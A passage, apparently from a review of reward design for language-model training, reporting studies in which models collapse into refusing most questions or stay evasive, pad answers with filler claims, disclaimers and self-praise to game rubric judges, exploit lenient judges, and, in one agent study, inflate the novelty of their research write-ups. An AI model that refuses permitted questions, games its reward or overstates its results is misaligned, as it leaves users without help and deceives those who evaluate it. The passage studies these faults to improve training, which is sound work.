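On short factual questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know". The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The shares of correct answers were calculated from the published error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

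| Benchmark | Version | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

The model avoided about 18 wrong answers on PopQA, and nearly five on GPQA, for each correct answer it lost. When told to guess, it did as well as before, with 20.6% correct on PopQA compared with 20.2% earlier, so it had not forgotten the correct answers.

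The model could have earned full marks by answering "I don't know" to every question, but it still attempted 45% of PopQA questions and got 60% of those wrong. The KL penalty probably kept it from abstaining more. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. This rule would have ended the run if answers had become much less useful, so the good results don't show how the model would have behaved if training on this reward had continued.

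The KL penalty was necessary. In a separate test, weakening it to β = 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers. The team doesn't name the model used in this test either, but the settings suggest it was the smaller Qwen3-4B, since they used 0.003 for that model's main results and 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers stayed useful. If so, the smaller model needed a stronger penalty, as a smaller model also did in Roit and colleagues' experiments with summaries.

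Training on the binary reward lowered chat quality less than training on a precision reward, the share of claims that evidence supported. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests, Qwen3-8B scored 54.7 before training and 53.9 after training on the binary reward, although its answers were shorter. It scored 42.2 after training on the precision reward. A model rewarded for the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict wrote correct but less relevant statements, which suggests that the problem was scoring claims one by one, whatever counted as an error.

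### Five methods rebuilt and compared

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They tested each in a setup close to the original, then compared all five by training them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reproduced none of the original results in full, and in the comparison no method substantially improved on the untrained model. The training budgets were smaller than in the original papers, so the comparison is better evidence of what the rewards encourage than of how well the methods can work.

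**Refusals.** Under KnowRL's scoring, refusing earns a higher expected score than answering if the model's chance of being right is below two thirds. KnowRL's developers first fine-tune the model on examples and then use reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage five times with different settings. The table shows how often the model refused to answer at the start, middle and end of training.

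| Settings | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| As in the paper, without the first stage | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| The same, with a bug in the fact check repaired | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Released code, without the first stage | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Released code, with the first stage | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

Four of the five runs collapsed into refusals, and their average reply shrank from 344 to 89 tokens. The run that followed the paper did not collapse, even though its average reward was about −0.64 and a refusal would have earned a full point for correctness.

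The likely explanation is that a model can learn that refusing is rewarded only if it sometimes refuses. The first stage made refusals rare, so training had almost none to reinforce. The released code uses a learning rate ten times as high, so each update changes the model much more, and with that setting even a few refusals at the start were enough for the model to learn to refuse. The scoring rule was the same in every run, so a developer cannot predict whether a particular run will reach the behaviour that earns the most reward just from knowing what that behaviour is.

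KnowRL's released model refuses most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions. On 500 of these questions, it refused 93.0% and answered two correctly, while the model it was trained from refused 10.2% and answered nine correctly. The trained model's reported accuracy was still higher, at 5.7% compared with 2.0%, because the measure leaves out refusals. Its two correct answers were counted against only the 35 questions it attempted.

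Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler claims" for claims that are true but don't address the prompt. They found many in biographies by models trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for smoothed precision and got nothing for relevance, which was worth at most 0.1. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

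These examples come from a run that left out the relevance credit by mistake. A second run that included it gave nearly the same results, probably because the credit was small compared with the reward for precision.

The reward rises with the number of filler claims, but it isn't clear that training on the reward caused the filler. In the second run, 36% of the biographies contained filler, which was at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. The untrained model also wrote filler. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for the trained model. On more varied requests, precision fell more for the trained model (15.3 points) than for the untrained one (12.7). These figures probably overstate the amount of filler, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels they checked.

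The runs were also too short to test the original claim that precision and detail can rise together. They lasted 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained only a small set of added parameters. In Amatya and colleagues' version of the original test, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on the more varied requests, while the number of supported claims fell by about 10% on both.

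FAITH, another of the five methods, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its biographies averaged three words and made only 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

This brevity came from fine-tuning, not from the reward. FAITH first fine-tunes the model on short answers from quiz-style datasets, and that stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to three. The average stayed at three after reinforcement learning. FAITH's result is therefore poor evidence that penalties make models write less, but it does show that precision is seriously flawed as a measure, because it ignores what a text leaves out. When Amatya and colleagues combined precision with recall, FAITH scored 0.04 and the untrained model scored 0.37.

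How answers without checkable claims are scored matters just as much. On the more varied requests, most of FAITH's answers contained no such claims, and Amatya and colleagues gave each of these a precision of zero. FAITH's average precision was then 10.1%, far below the untrained model's 61.8%. Excluding those answers would have raised FAITH's average to 78.1%.

**Precision and recall in preference training.** The two remaining methods, FLAME and FactAlign, train models on previously collected judgements of answers. FLAME ranks answers to factual questions by precision. In the common comparison, it reduced the number of supported claims in biographies from 12.0 to 10.6 and did not improve precision. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model, FLAME won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons against a model with ordinary training, down from the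 published 51.2%. They had to replace the original reward models and judge, which may explain some of the gap.

FactAlign counts an answer as good if its combined score for precision and recall is above the model's average. The recall part rises until the answer has 100 supported claims, so leaving out correct claims lowers the score. The released FactAlign model made almost as many claims as its starting model, 45.2 against 46.0. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0, and supported ones rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Developers would want this result from a factuality reward, but it depended on more than the recall credit. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general conversation data that FactAlign also uses, its combined score fell by 2.6 points.

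### Penalties for unsafe answers

Developers encountered the same difficulty when they trained models not to cause harm. A refusal is unlikely to contain dangerous instructions, so a judge who looks only for harm will seldom fault it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm can produce "safe" answers that don't meet the person's needs. The company collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and trained its assistant on both.

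*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the assistant still became evasive. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowd workers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The workers chose between two replies, so an evasive reply only had to look less harmful than the other to win. Rewarding helpfulness on other requests was not enough to stop the evasiveness from spreading.

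Anthropic responded by changing what counted as a good refusal. The new assistant would still decline unethical requests, but it was supposed to engage with them and explain its objections. This gives a judge a reason to prefer one harmless reply to another, which a simple check for harm can't provide.

OpenAI extended the idea to requests that are neither clearly innocent nor clearly malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that scores the model's answer instead of deciding from the request whether to refuse. Unsafe answers lose more points when the danger is more severe, and answers gain points for helping directly or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer course.

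A user might ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. The model could refuse, explain how to store and use the products safely, or give detailed instructions for making a toxic gas. In this example, the replies would score 0, 0.6 and 1 for helpfulness, and the dangerous instructions would receive a penalty of 1.

| Reply | Safety penalty only | Helpfulness minus penalty | Helpfulness × safety |
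|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe advice | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous instructions | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is only the penalty, the refusal and the safe advice tie. Subtracting the penalty from helpfulness puts the safe advice first, but only because the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 0.3, the dangerous instructions would score 0.7 and rank first. Multiplying helpfulness by a safety score of 1 for the harmless replies and 0 for the dangerous one avoids this problem, because the dangerous reply then scores zero however helpful it is.

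OpenAI reports that safe-completion training made answers to such dual-use requests safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the model substantially more helpful. It found these improvements in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5, which had this training, with the older o3, which had learned to refuse. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the change in reward caused the improvements, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

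## What goes wrong when strengths earn the points

When a reward only credits strengths and nothing penalises errors or length, the highest-scoring answer contains everything the model can think of. This is the opposite fault to that of a reward that only deducts for errors. Adding a sentence that has a probability q of meeting a rubric item worth b points changes the expected reward by q × b, which is never negative. Even a remark with a 2% chance of meeting a 4-point item adds 0.08 points to the expected reward.

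A few absence criteria don't remove this incentive, because a judge usually marks each one as met or not met for the whole answer. The expected penalty for adding another claim therefore shrinks as the answer gets longer. Suppose an item gives 5 points for containing no false statement, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true. The first claim lowers the expected score on this item by 0.25 points. The thirty-first lowers it by only about 0.05, because an answer with thirty claims has probably lost the 5 points already.

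Economists describe a similar problem in the workplace. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI research and peer review, cites Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 explanation that rewarding measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. In a rubric, the measurable part is whatever its author listed.

### More complete but less accurate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with automatically generated rubrics as the reward. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

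With the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner both times. In 304 of these, they chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it, while the reverse happened only 8 times. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
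|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which probably widened the gap. Those instructions are sensible for medicine, but they count against the way the trained model had learned to write. No human judges compared the answers.

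To explain the result, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items by what it is that each checks. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The table shows how often the model's answers met each type of item.

| Type of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
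| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Is free of incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains came on disclaimers and topic mentions, which are among the easiest items to satisfy. A model can add advice to see a doctor to any medical answer, but it can state a specific fact only if it has learned it.

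The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across answers to the same prompt at different points in training, length correlated with the share of presence criteria met (0.53) but not with absence criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. A factual precision score would not show this increase because it measures only the proportion.

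Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these links are correlational. They did not train a model on rubrics with a different mix of items, so they can't say that the mix caused the decline. They also tested the same model on HealthBench, whose rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight. The pattern was the same but milder, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. This is weak evidence for more balanced rubrics, because HealthBench's rubrics played no part in the training and the judges who gave these ratings never saw them.

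### Credit for things the answer lacks

These results came from a run with a fairly accurate training judge, which agreed with the stronger judges on 92% of medical items. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the loss of overall quality was more than twice as large. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the medical items that this judge had newly credited. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of these items early in training and 65% by the end. The training judge often credited an item when the answer met only one of its two requirements, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one.

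In the extreme case, the judge awards the point even though the required content is missing altogether. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One rubric item requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the item as met.

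To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited for meeting an item. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the item and leave the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. These figures may be somewhat high because GPT-5.5 could have failed to delete some of the required content.

With a judge this lenient, a rubric of strengths can reward the same evasive text that deduction scoring rewards. Text C says the answer about the buses depends on local circumstances. If the council's rubric had an item for taking local circumstances into account, such a judge might well give it the points.

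In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each item three scores: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The item earns only the lowest of the three. Their full method also rewrites unclear items and shifts weight towards kinds of items that the model often fails. Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions was 10.56 with a fixed rubric and 13.02 with the full method. Removing the evidence checks from the full method lowered the score by 1.22 points, and freezing the items and their weights lowered it by 3.17. Each version ran only once, so the 1.22-point difference may be chance.

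General items make a judge's leniency easier to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that items such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a model can satisfy them everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and, during training, had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade its answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 20 points from its peak.

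To counter this, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step, so that no trick earns points every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining items, which keeps their scores comparable. With about half the items dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in science training was 57.4, compared with 50.4 when none were dropped. That score had peaked at 69.8, so dropping items slowed the decline but did not stop it.

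### Changing how the points combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the harm comes from the rubric items themselves or from adding up their points. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 of the model's medical answers and rescored them with a typical rubric. Naming one more relevant thing, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score, because the rubric had no item against it.

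They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical rubrics, combining the points in different ways. Coverage is the share of points the answers earned on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. A language model scored both.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
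|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of all items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training the model on the sum of the item scores raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A shorter length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it also stopped the model from learning.

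Grouping the items helped more. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every item in it, so an easy item earns nothing unless the answer also meets the hard ones. Suppose the council's rubric puts the link with the hospital (6 points) and a workable remedy (4 points) in one group worth 10. The model finds the link in 20% of its answers and, independently, proposes a remedy in 50%. If it proposed remedies 40 percentage points more often, its average score would rise by 1.6 points under a plain sum but by only 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in the group. If it found the link 40 points more often, its average would rise by 2.4 under the sum and 2.0 in the group. Improving on the hard item is therefore worth 2.5 times as much as improving equally on the easy one when the items are grouped, compared with 1.5 times under the sum.

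The failure clauses are the closest thing to penalties in this experiment. Each one cancels a group's credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. They raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Changing how the credits were combined had a larger effect than adding the clauses.

No version matched the untrained model's appropriateness score. The best one wrote answers about three times as long, because each additional group still earned points. The training prompts were not the problem, since fine-tuning the model on example answers to similar medical prompts, without a reward, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as the best reward.

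The harm also depends on the task. Under a plain sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model in writing almost every time. The researchers can't yet explain why writing improved, though they mention that a writing model may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

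Another approach keeps the sum but gives less weight to items that the model already meets. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate how close the best current answers come to satisfying each item, as a number P between 0 and 1, and multiply the item's weight by (1 − P)². An item with P = 0.5 then counts 25 times as much as an equally weighted item with P = 0.9.

Training with fixed weights made three models' answers about three to six times as long. Focal Reward, which adjusts the weights, produced answers that were 17% to 32% shorter and scored 1.4 to 2.5 points higher on average across six benchmarks. These answers were still at least twice as long as the untrained models' answers, so adjusting the weights reduces padding but doesn't eliminate it.

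Huang and colleagues also tried two harsher rules, one that applied a veto and one that based the reward mainly on the lowest-scoring item. With the largest model, these averaged 61.4 and 61.3, compared with 65.5 for a plain sum with equal weights. The harsh rules probably did worse because they give too many answers the same score. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put a whole rubric into one group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

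A milder veto withholds only the credit for strengths. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains models to answer questions about long documents and gives rubric credit only if the final answer is correct. When the researchers also gave this credit to wrong answers, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model increasingly listed names from the documents. *RLMR* (2025) similarly gives a negative advantage to any piece of creative writing that breaks the prompt's requirements, however good its prose.

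None of these experiments varies the ratio of credits to penalties step by step while keeping everything else the same. Gunjal and colleagues came close when they removed the pitfalls from their rubrics. This made no difference, but their model may never have made the mistakes those pitfalls described.

### Which list is harder to write

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics contain so few penalties because their writers can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should have, but can't list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false.

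In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue almost the reverse for creative writing and counselling. They say nobody can fully write down what makes such text good, and a rubric rewards only what its writers thought of.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different tasks. Doctors largely agree on what an answer about a feverish baby should contain, but nobody can list in advance what will make an unwritten story good. Even when authors can't predict a model's faults, they may be able to list them after reading its output, as GPT-5.4 did with the video scripts in *RARE*.

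### Imitations of depth

If nobody can list the strengths of a story, a developer can train a reward model on people's choices between stories and use its scores as the credit. But a language model can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a language model trained this way began adding explanations and praise of its own writing to the end of its responses. The average length of these additions was 417, out of 1,872 for the whole response. In a version trained with a different kind of reward model and a different training method, the additions averaged 58 out of 1,292.

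Baldo and colleagues found subtler imitations when they trained a model to write short stories. Characters exchanged contradictory lines that sounded profound, such as "I want to die" answered by "You are dead", or lectured each other on philosophy. Ordinary heroes turned out to be holding the world together, including a sheep that alone prevented the destruction of continents. Other stories continued past their natural ending to restate the theme in a poetic last line. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

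Rewarding insight or originality might produce ornate prose like this, but the experiment can't show what a separate originality score would do, because its reward was a general prediction of which story people would prefer. The "galactic" stories suggest a weakness in scoring texts one at a time. A theme can look original in a single story even if the model uses it in every other story.

Models also exaggerate the novelty of research even when they aren't rewarded for it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents do research on their own. In the write-ups, Claude Code would call the work "the first ever paper" in its field or claim "seminal contributions", regardless of what the agents had found. Training on a novelty score could easily reinforce this habit if the judge accepted such claims without checking them. The lenient judging that Fan and Yoon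 measured makes that plausible, although they tested medical items, not claims of novelty.

### Penalties discovered during training

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model as the source of credit and subtracts penalties for faults that appear during training:

reward = preference score − λ × number of penalties triggered

The penalty weight λ is 0.5. Every five training steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the latest answers along with their preference scores. It looks for faults in the answers that the reward model scores highly, and can add one penalty at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list. A penalty is dropped once no sampled answer triggers it.

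The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks, stories and counselling. The reward model for stories was trained on readers' preferences, and the one for counselling on clinical psychologists' judgements. Separate benchmarks measured quality, from 0 to 100 for stories and from 1 to 6 for counselling. The late scores are averages over the last 50 steps.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Late score | Late preference score |
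|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Preference score only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |
| Counselling | Preference score only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

With the preference score alone, quality peaked and then declined while the preference score kept rising. With penalties added, quality peaked higher and declined much less, even though the preference score was lower. The largest gain in counselling was on the scale for natural, unformulaic replies, where the late score rose from 2.52 to 3.66.

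GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the final texts, so its scores could have favoured the penalised version. Scores from two other models showed gains at least as large on the same counselling conversations. The team reports no such check for the stories.

The deductions didn't make these texts bland, because the reward also included a preference score. Suppose a lively story has a preference score of 12 but triggers three penalties totaling 1.5, while a good plain story scores 11 and a dull one scores 6, both without penalties. Their rewards are 10.5, 11 and 6. With penalties alone, the plain and dull stories would tie. The preference score puts the plain story ahead of the dull one, and the penalties keep the lively story from winning through tricks.

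The size of λ limits how much quality the model will give up to avoid a penalty. The late stories trained with penalties scored 1.26 points lower on preference than the others, which equals about two and a half penalties. A much larger λ could make it worthwhile to drop anything that might trigger a penalty, but Baldo and colleagues report results only for λ = 0.5.

They also tried training the counselling reward model itself on the discovered faults, adding about 15,000 pairs of replies in which one reply triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. The new reward model was as easy to exploit as the old one, and most of the faults that GLM 5.2 then found were different. One was a new kind of fault, in which replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", closed the conversation without acknowledging anything the person had said. Many of the original penalties had been for long-winded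 replies, so the new reward model may have learned to favour short ones.
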